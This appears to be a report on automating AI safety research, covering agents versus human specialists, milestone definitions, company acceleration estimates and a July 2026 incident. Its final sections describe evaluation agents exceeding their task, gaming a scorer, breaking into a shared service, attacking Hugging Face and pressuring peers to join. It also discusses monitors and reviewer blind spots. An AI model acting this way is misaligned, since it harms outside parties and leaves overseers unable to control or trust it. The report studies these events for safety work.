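The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case the top method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. The effect on general ability is less clear. After training, the models were worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The samples were too small to establish any one of these drops, but a drop in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance.

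People did important work before the agents started by choosing the tests. When the researchers scored one team of agents on a single test for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two related tests, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. More agents would only have found methods that scored higher on a test that measured the wrong thing.

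For a comparison with people, the researchers recruited 28 specialists who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. They wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average:

| Failure | Human proposals | Agents' best score | Hours to pass the best human proposal |
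|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 67% | 14.5 |
| Deception | 6 | 82% | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 26% | 7.4 |
| Social bias | 4 | 60% | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 41% | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 79% | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 96% | 0 |

On jailbreaks, for example, the best human proposal closed 10% of the gap. On social bias and reward hacking, every human proposal scored zero.

The amounts of labour were similar. Five agents working for 6.4 hours put in 32 hours, and the specialists had up to about 34 hours per failure. Unlike the agents, the specialists never saw a result. They wrote a method, which the researchers implemented and scored once. A version of the paper with the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) calls the proposals "one-shot" in its summary.

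For this reason, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, which inflates it, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the specialists they recruited. They interpret the result as pointing to a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find many promising methods, and people refine them. This is attractive because an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the chips for training, while a specialist cost $150. At the specialists' rate, the two researchers' week in the earlier experiment would have cost about $17,000, almost as much as the nine agents.

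### Why starting ideas did not help

Chen and colleagues also gave the human proposals to the agents. They launched 30 runs that each began with one proposal and 30 that began with none, and the two groups did about equally well. This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, where assigned directions raised the score.

A further test on jailbreaks explains part of the difference. The researchers compared teams of five agents with no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams in which each agent had a different one. They ran seven teams of each kind. To measure variety, they sorted the proposed methods into eight families and calculated the Shannon entropy,

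H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family i. The number 2^H says how many equally popular families would give the same variety. If all eight were equally common, H would be 3 and 2^H would be 8.

Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 families, while teams with one shared idea started at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

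Assigning directions kept the agents' methods different in the first experiment but not in the second, possibly in part because the instructions differed. Wen and colleagues assigned broad directions, so an agent could change its method without adopting the same one as everyone else. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a complete, specific method and told it that it could switch if something else clearly worked better. Their agents also read the same literature survey and could see which method was leading.

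The problems also differed. Weak-to-strong supervision had no established solution, and most published methods scored around 0.2, so a team that settled early was likely to settle on a poor method, whereas sycophancy and jailbreaks have well-known remedies. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used a variant of the same published approach. If the standard approach is good, five agents can all usefully refine it, and variety may add little. Across the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely the agents explored and how well they did.

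Variety probably matters most when nobody knows where to look for the answer. The two studies fit that explanation, but they also used different models, tests and instructions. The August study never kept its agents apart long enough to test whether lasting variety would help. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising, the scores were as good as before or better. In separate simulated conversations, the surprising method was much safer on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy.

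Sharing results seems to help even though it makes the agents' work more alike. On sycophancy, a team with the shared forum closed 23.3% of the gap, and a team without it closed 17.1%. Chen and colleagues warn that they ran each condition once and that repeated runs often differ by more than this. If the difference is real, part of the benefit of running copies comes from their reading one another's work, and a developer has to weigh that against the loss of variety.

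In the longest runs, more labour stopped helping surprisingly soon. Twelve agents spent a week training a 72-billion-parameter model on ten problems at once, a partly different list that included self-harm and misinformation as well as deception. Their score reached 20 on the first day and 39 by the third. In the remaining 80 hours, or up to 960 agent-hours, they submitted another 112 models, none of which scored higher. A different approach might have raised the score.

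The August study also includes a first attempt at the bootstrapping step. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was improving the same measure that the researchers used to judge it, while Anthropic's full training had to make the model safe in many other ways.

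### Questions without a score

In both Anthropic studies, the agents could use a numerical score to judge whether an idea was good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. The researchers gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results.

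The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas. They tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped the hypotheses too quickly and wrote long papers about what had not worked. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but mixed serious faults with trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better study.

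These are failures of judgment, and more time probably would not have fixed them. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use. Kirgis and colleagues think extra time would have led to longer papers with the same weaknesses.

Many copies might still help, since the study didn't test a large team. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing a good paper, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Somebody would then have to pick it out from the rest. The AI reviewers that the agents used to check their own work never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether those reviewers would recognise a good one. The original authors could recognise one, but each careful review took an expert days.

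Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The original researchers had also spent months on their questions, rather than six days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI self-improvement will soon run out of control. However, they repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They could not use Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. They plan to test it and other newer models.

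Opus 4.8 did the research in both the August study and this one. Within hours, five copies of it beat the proposals of 28 specialists, but given six days, it could not write an acceptable paper. No single level of human ability describes both results. When each attempt gets a reliable score, a team can make up for weak judgment by trying many things, as chess programs do by searching further ahead, but without a score, each copy's judgment limits the whole team.

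Chen and colleagues consider their task comparatively safe to automate because tests decide whether a method works, rather than a person who might be fooled by a flawed result. As long as the tests are good, that argument holds however clever the copies are and however many there are. It doesn't apply when agents study whether a model is scheming, because no existing test gives the right answer. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train agents for work that people cannot score themselves. The production trial suggests that the agents have not found such a solution yet.

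## Milestones and safety thresholds that count speed or copies

Forecasters and AI companies have tried to define stages in the automation of AI research more precisely than the term "human-level" does. Some definitions describe the work one instance can do, while others include its speed, the number of copies or the pace of research at a whole company.

### The superhuman coder

The scenario *AI 2027* includes a milestone called the superhuman coder. To meet the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company using 5% of its computing power must be able to run 30 agents for each of its research engineers, and the agents must on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than its best engineer. Forethought's interviews used the same multiples, which raise effective labour about 164-fold if the parallelization exponent λ is 0.5.

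The definition doesn't require any agent to write a program that the best engineer couldn't have written. One agent working at ordinary speed would be a superb colleague, but few people would call it superhuman. Speed and number make the agents superhuman, with two small qualifications. First, each agent must cover the specialities of all the company's researchers, which no single engineer does. Second, an agent could reach the thirtyfold speed partly through better judgment, by making fewer wrong turns, because the definition measures how long a task takes rather than how fast the agent types or thinks.

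The tasks include carrying out experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to choose research directions at least as well as the median researcher at a leading company, but they didn't make this a requirement.

One of their forecasting methods separates ability from speed. It lists the gaps between the AI of 2025 and the superhuman coder, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made tests. Near the end of the list is a system that can do an AI company's actual projects at the cost and speed of a human engineer. Lifland's median estimate was that making such a system cheap and fast enough to meet the thirtyfold standards would take another 6.9 months at the 2024 rate of progress. A group of professional forecasters estimated 13.5 months. They based these estimates on how quickly AI abilities have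 become cheaper, so the agents wouldn't need to get better at coding in that time.

A company could also get closer to the milestone by buying chips, because 5% of a larger supply runs more agents, or by employing fewer engineers, because the definition counts agents per engineer.

The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, extends the same idea to the whole job, which includes choosing experiments well as well as carrying them out. It can do the work of the best human AI researcher, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. Only the later milestones require a mind better than any human's. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes superintelligence as much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In the scenario, it arrives about a year after automated coding, and over that year the meaning of "superhuman" shifts from speed and numbers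 to quality.

### The length of a task

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method extends a trend in "time horizons", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times hired programmers on a collection of tasks, then sees how often a model completes the same tasks. One example, given by the newsletter Understanding AI, is speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes human programmers about eight hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. GPT-2 could complete only tasks that took people about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that took around three hours.

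The newsletter calls the longer tasks 5,400 times "harder", though a long task may consist of many easy steps. Keeping track of those steps is still an ability that a single instance has or lacks, and the time horizon is a reasonable measure of that part of per-instance capability.

METR's time horizon ignores speed because METR sets the length of a task by timing people. A model that finishes an eight-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that needs two days. From METR's data, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the models of early 2025 were about five times as fast as people on average and about 30 times cheaper on the median task. They had to add separate requirements for speed and cost because a model with a long horizon could still be slow or expensive.

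METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, which is easy to mistake for how long the model works. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as a finding that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours. If Mythos Preview was five times as fast as a person, it would need only about three hours for a 16-hour task.

The number of copies doesn't count either, although it can change what a company gets done. If one attempt at a task succeeds half the time, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 97% of the time. A company that can reliably recognise success can therefore complete longer tasks with several copies than with one. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems with numerical scores, a model can make several attempts and keep the best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored roughly 0.6 this way, while the median person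 scored 0.12 in two hours and 0.66 in eight.

Even as a measure of ability, the horizon is hard to convert into a research milestone. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic guessed six weeks.

### One researcher's job or a company's pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links the company's safeguards to what its models can do. Under the October 2024 version, a model reached the AI research threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only researcher" at Anthropic or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. In March 2025 the company split these into separate levels with different safeguards.

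The entry-level standard describes one worker's job, and a model can meet it whether it takes a minute or a week and whether the company can afford one copy or a million. The acceleration standard covers the combined result of everything the company and its models do. A model would meet it if AI progressed as much in one year as it did in an average two years between 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic measured progress in effective computing power, which counts a better algorithm as extra chips, and estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Any mixture of better judgment, higher speed and more copies could produce that growth.

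OpenAI's thresholds first described the work of a single system, and later moved towards counting speed or copies. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a category called model autonomy. One way for a model to reach the "High" level was to complete any well-defined machine-learning project that would take an expert a few hours, and one way to reach "Critical" was to do AI research with no human help.

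The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework introduced a category for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold counts copies, but only one per researcher. If λ, the exponent on the number of workers, is 0.5, doubling a workforce of equally good people raises effective labour by about 40%.

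A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustaining that pace for several months. The first condition doesn't specify whether "superhuman" means faster, cheaper or wiser. A company with many ordinary but very fast AI researchers might therefore meet the second condition while people still disagreed about whether it had met the first.

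The "automated research intern" is an OpenAI development goal rather than a safety threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company announced in September 2026 that it had reached this goal. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

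| Milestone or measure | Ability of one instance | Speed | Copies | Pace of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, superhuman coder | Best engineer's coding | 30 times the best engineer's | 30 per research engineer | – |
| *AI 2027*, superhuman AI researcher | Best researcher's whole job | Faster than a person | Many | – |
| METR's time horizon | Length of task it completes half the time | – | – | – |
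| Anthropic, entry-level researcher | One junior job | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | – | – | – | Twice the earlier pace |
| OpenAI High (2025) | A mid-career engineer's help | – | One per researcher | – |
| OpenAI Critical (2025), by ability | "Superhuman" research scientist | Not specified | Not specified | – |
| OpenAI Critical (2025), by pace | – | – | – | Five times the 2024 pace |
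| OpenAI research intern | Tasks of up to a few days, with direction | – | – | – |

A rule that applies to one model may also do little to reduce total computing use. In August 2026, early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical abilities in hacking led OpenAI to restrict where its researchers could run the model. Over the next week, the number of chips they assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but they assigned 17.2% more to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction may still have been worthwhile, since it concerned Astra's hacking skills, but a similar one would be a poor way to slow research that had become too fast.

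### Past the entry-level bar

Calling a system "entry-level" understates how important it would be. A company with a model that can do everything a new researcher does could run thousands of copies all night, paying much less for each than for an employee. Together, the copies could do an enormous amount of junior work, even if none of them ever progressed to senior work.

How much this speeds up the company depends on how much of its work a new researcher could do. If that share is 40%, and the copies do it almost instantly, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to about 1.7 times. If senior staff also spend most of their day on tasks they could hand to a junior colleague, the share might be 75% and the limit 4 times. A company that reaches the entry-level threshold could therefore see either a small or a large speedup in its research.

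In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to be more exact about such gains. He objects to a figure in the system card (the safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had surveyed its staff and seemed to claim that their productivity had risen fourfold, but it did not explain what this meant.

Greenblatt defines "serial labor acceleration" as how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work to make up for losing AI. "Parallel labor acceleration" is how many times larger the staff would have to be instead. Greenblatt considers a given parallel acceleration much less useful than a serial acceleration of the same size. At λ = 0.5, a company would need 16 times as many people to match a fourfold gain in speed.

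He also distinguishes both from the share of work that AI does. People may give AI agents low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. People also spend time learning enough about a problem to explain it to an agent, and it is unclear whether to count that as their work or the agent's.

He then estimates what faster staff would do for AI progress. If L is the serial labour acceleration and C is the growth in computing power for experiments, his guess is

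pace of research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Fourfold acceleration with no extra chips gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15. But he attributes only two-thirds of AI progress to research of this kind and the rest to larger training runs, so the overall pace is

(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

A company whose staff worked four times faster would thus come close to the threshold of a doubled pace, which Anthropic was still using in 2026. Greenblatt calculates that about 5.3-fold acceleration would be enough. Anthropic's system card put the necessary gain at about ten times what Anthropic had observed, or about 40-fold if the survey figure is the right starting point. The threshold is clear enough, but these estimates differ on how much help each worker needs before the company reaches it.

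Greenblatt doubted that the fourfold figure described serial acceleration. His own guess was about 1.55, which by his formula speeds up overall progress by a little under 20%. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

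That criticism fits an older argument for dropping "human-level" as a safety label. According to this argument, people care about human-level AI because it might transform research or seize power, so it is better to define those abilities directly. An AI may acquire them while it is still worse than people at many things. A missing ability is reassuring only if the danger depends on it. Go programs, for example, could beat the best players while still having a weakness that a much weaker player could exploit. Anyone who saw only that weakness would have badly underestimated the programs.

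The argument also counters those who expect too much of AI labelled "human-level". If an AI were no more useful than one human researcher, it would speed up research no more than hiring one person. Any larger effect must come from ways it is already superhuman, such as its low cost, its broad knowledge or the ease of copying it. Defenders of the label can reply that people need a short name for advanced AI and that most roughly understand this one. That is a good reason to keep using it in conversation, but a safety rule has room for a longer definition.

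### Agents at work

By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours per human workday, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for every human day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully explains that the figure measures how long agents run, not how much human-equivalent work they do. In an hour, an agent might write a week's worth of code, wait for a training run, or pursue an idea that its user then discards.

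Usage also varied widely around the average. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

The agents still needed a lot of human help. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and estimate how long a person would have taken. When agents succeeded at tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once in over half of the cases. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people continued to set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

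The need for human intervention limits how many copies are worth running. If each agent needs ten minutes of attention an hour, one researcher can keep only six busy, even if the company can afford 600. Agents with better judgment would do better work and need less attention, so each researcher could run more of them. A modest improvement in judgment could therefore produce a large increase in total output.

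Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, compared with the nine that worked on weak-to-strong supervision. At a company with 1,000 research engineers, 30,000 would be enough agents to meet the superhuman coder definition, but each would also have to match the best engineer and work 30 times faster.

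Anthropic also estimated how much of its research Claude "leads", using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level, Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction for more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based these ratings on internal records, including Slack messages.

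All these figures come from the companies themselves, and even if they are accurate, none of them measures speed. If Claude had done 26% of the work without taking any of people's time, and nothing else had changed, the staff would finish their work about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helped with most of the remaining work, but people spent time supervising the 26%.

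### Anthropic's pace doubles

Until autumn 2026, Anthropic's published estimates of its own acceleration stayed below 2x. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.5x or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x.

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the main evidence was Anthropic's index of benchmark results, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5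 to 2.8). METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer, unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing to an outside measurement of a company's total research pace, though outsiders can't fully check it. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

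The estimate also depends on which models and methods are used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR could not tell whether the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or other companies had tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, where many attempts and long searches help most. Progress in the judgment that alignment research needs could be slower.

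METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, and that most research progress did not yet come from AI working alone. The company may therefore have doubled its pace without a system that could fully replace a researcher. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility. A developer that watched only for an AI able to do an entire job would have missed the acceleration.

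Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is less certain. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy used 2018 to early 2024 as the baseline for progress, while METR used the period after that, so progress could be twice as fast by only one of these measures.

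Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which he promised that the company would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

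The figures for a doubled pace, 30,000 agents and staff working up to 12 times faster can all be roughly right. The last comes from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated the effect of the latest model on their own work. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a serial labour acceleration of about 3.8. He also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in place of 0.55, which would require accelerations of about 3 and 11. Staff could be 12 times faster at some tasks and about 4 times faster overall, while the models improved less than twice as fast because experiments and training runs still needed chips.

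On these numbers, the acceleration was much larger than Greenblatt had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

The doubled pace applies to the models' abilities, and nobody has published a similar estimate for alignment research. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12% within the research that AI carried out. Safety research often needs fewer chips, so its share of people's time may be larger. Leike argues that equal help would favour alignment because so few people work on it, but his argument depends on the agents being divided more evenly than this.

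People also have to supervise the agents, though machines now do much of that work. In August, automated monitors checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. They also flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a person.

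## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and safety in large groups

A developer can study one copy of a model closely, test it for months and retrain it when it misbehaves. A bootstrapping plan then runs thousands or millions of copies that interact. How well tests of one copy predict the group's behavior was mostly a theoretical question until July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

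### Whether individual safety adds up

Part of Samin's objection to OpenAI's 2023 plan was that many dynamics that hardly matter in one human-level system could make a giant system of fast copies go badly wrong. For example, one researcher who slightly overstates results does little harm, but a thousand who build on one another's overstatements could take a project far in the wrong direction before anyone checked. His objection depends on interaction producing behaviour that nobody can predict from the members alone. It also depends on the members acting together, and another participant asked why a cluster of human-level minds would start cooperating at all.

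In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) compared a group of generally intelligent AIs with a single system that can do as much intellectual work as the whole group. The members of a group have to send one another messages, which people might be able to read, and a developer could limit how much they send. If members have different goals, the group may also be less single-minded. But competition among members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, and a group is harder to retrain because it is difficult to work out which agents to reward when many succeed or fail together.

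Ngo concluded that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the members. He thought it was unclear whether a group or a single system was preferable for any given training method. The hope about conflicting goals requires members with different goals, and copies of one model may not have them. A commenter doubted the hope about messages because agents with a tight limit on communication would compress their messages until they looked like noise to anyone else.

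The essay *The IABIED statement is not literally true* is more optimistic. It disputes the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods will kill everyone. The essay's author, who works at the European AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity, gives a counterexample in eight steps:

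1. Some people are so clever and so good at teamwork that billions of emulations of them, running at 100 times human speed, would soon surpass humanity in science, economics and war.
2. Some of these people are also decent enough that their copies would probably not kill everyone.
3. Methods like today's can probably produce AIs that are as clever, cooperative and decent as these people, and that stay so for years under normal conditions.
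4. Billions of copies of such an AI at 100 times human speed would also surpass humanity.
5. That collective is a superintelligence by the book's own definition, which asks for a mind much more capable than any human at almost every task.
6. The collective would probably not kill everyone.
7. Its developers would have used methods like today's, plus more speed and more chips.
8. So it is possible to build a superintelligence that is not overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone.

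As precautions, the author suggests running no copy for more than 20 years of its own time, and most for less than one, so that the majority always stay close to the original. At 100 times human speed, those limits are 73 days and less than four days of calendar time. A younger copy would also monitor each older one.

Each copy in this collective is human-level, but together the copies are superhuman. The author relies on this difference, because each copy is too weak to take over the world and people can therefore safely study and correct it. The argument also depends on two contentious premises, that today's methods can produce a reliably decent AI and that it stays decent when copied billions of times. The author calls the first perhaps the most contentious point and admits that the second isn't obvious, but sees no reason why the second would be overwhelmingly likely to fail.

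That is a low bar. A commenter objected that a civilisation of human-level systems differs from one such system in many ways, and might build a much more powerful misaligned AI, as humans seem likely to do. The author conceded that relying on the scheme would be "deeply irresponsible" and carry a worryingly high chance of extinction, and claimed only that it wasn't more than 90% certain to fail. Samin could accept nearly all of this, because the essay doesn't claim to explain why the whole system would be safe.

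### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

The author worries that bad behaviour might spread, for instance through a jailbreak that works on every copy. To prevent this, the author proposes that each copy give itself slightly different filters, and that many copies then check each action. More of them should then notice a problem than fall for it.

This works well if the copies make different mistakes. Suppose a copy misses one sabotaged experiment in ten. If misses are independent, five copies will all miss the same one only once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose that half of one copy's misses come from a blind spot that all the copies share. The chance that n reviewers all miss the sabotage is

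a + (1 − a) × b^n

where a is the chance that the sabotage falls in the shared blind spot (here 0.05) and b is the chance that a copy misses it for some other reason (about 0.053).

| Copies that review the experiment | All miss it, if misses are independent | All miss it, if half of one copy's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | practically never | 5.0% |

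Extra copies add almost nothing after the second reviewer. Different filters would help if they made the blind spot smaller, but a filter that rewords a message may not change the reader's judgment.

### A group that nobody intended

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was "comparable in scale" to Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the group's reach did not come from a much larger model.

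Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of those mentioned in the agents' conversations. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software service, and began leaving one another notes.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, uses the messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. Three hours after the first note on the main message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

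The agents quickly set up mailboxes, claimed ownership of shared projects, and adopted rules for putting a plan on hold or vetoing it. One agent with a large budget gave out around 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. The coordination sometimes broke down, as when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

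Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of the first notes, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that would prove success on their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. AI-generated summaries of 100 agents' reasoning support this conclusion, with 97 showing interest in the scorer. However, 89 were also looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts, and OpenAI describes the episode as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two motives overlapped, and both were aimed at passing the test by cheating.

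OpenAI had never set up the kind of scorer the agents feared, so they could have submitted their improper answers on the first day and passed.

### What communication added

McAleese doubted that extra copies would do much better work, but Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Part of the reason was that some agents sacrificed themselves to get information for the others. An agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so an agent working alone can't learn from being scored. In a group, one agent can submit while the others study what happens. Agents that were running out of budget volunteered to do this, and recruiters pressured those that hesitated. One recruiter told an agent that its own chances were already ruined, but that the information could save hundreds of others.

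This required agents that would risk their own task for the group, but it didn't require an agent with better ideas than the rest. That willingness partly answers the question of why human-level minds would cooperate. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and that some of the cooperation may have distracted them.

Communication also affected what agents were willing to do. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One summed up its decision as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that recognised an attack as malicious and refused to take part, and another that vetoed a proposal to email a researcher from a hijacked system. But these concerns rarely limited what the group did. The optimistic essay expects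 that enough copies will notice when things go wrong, but in this incident most of the many agents that noticed carried on anyway.

A test of one isolated agent can't measure how readily it would join such a group, because there is no group for it to join. Separate tests can also miss the rare agent that would start one. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a developer that tests 100 agents separately has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, but a run of 20,000 agents has an 86% chance of including at least one that would. Once the board exists, the others only have to read and reply. Showing a single agent a simulated board would be a much better test, but the developer would first have to guess what thousands of agents might say to one another.

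### Agents with a record

Still, these agents had not been safe individually, so the incident doesn't show that individually safe agents become dangerous together. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not reach some files it needed, and it tried unsuccessfully to break through the shared software service to get them. According to OpenAI, the first note from one agent to others came four days later.

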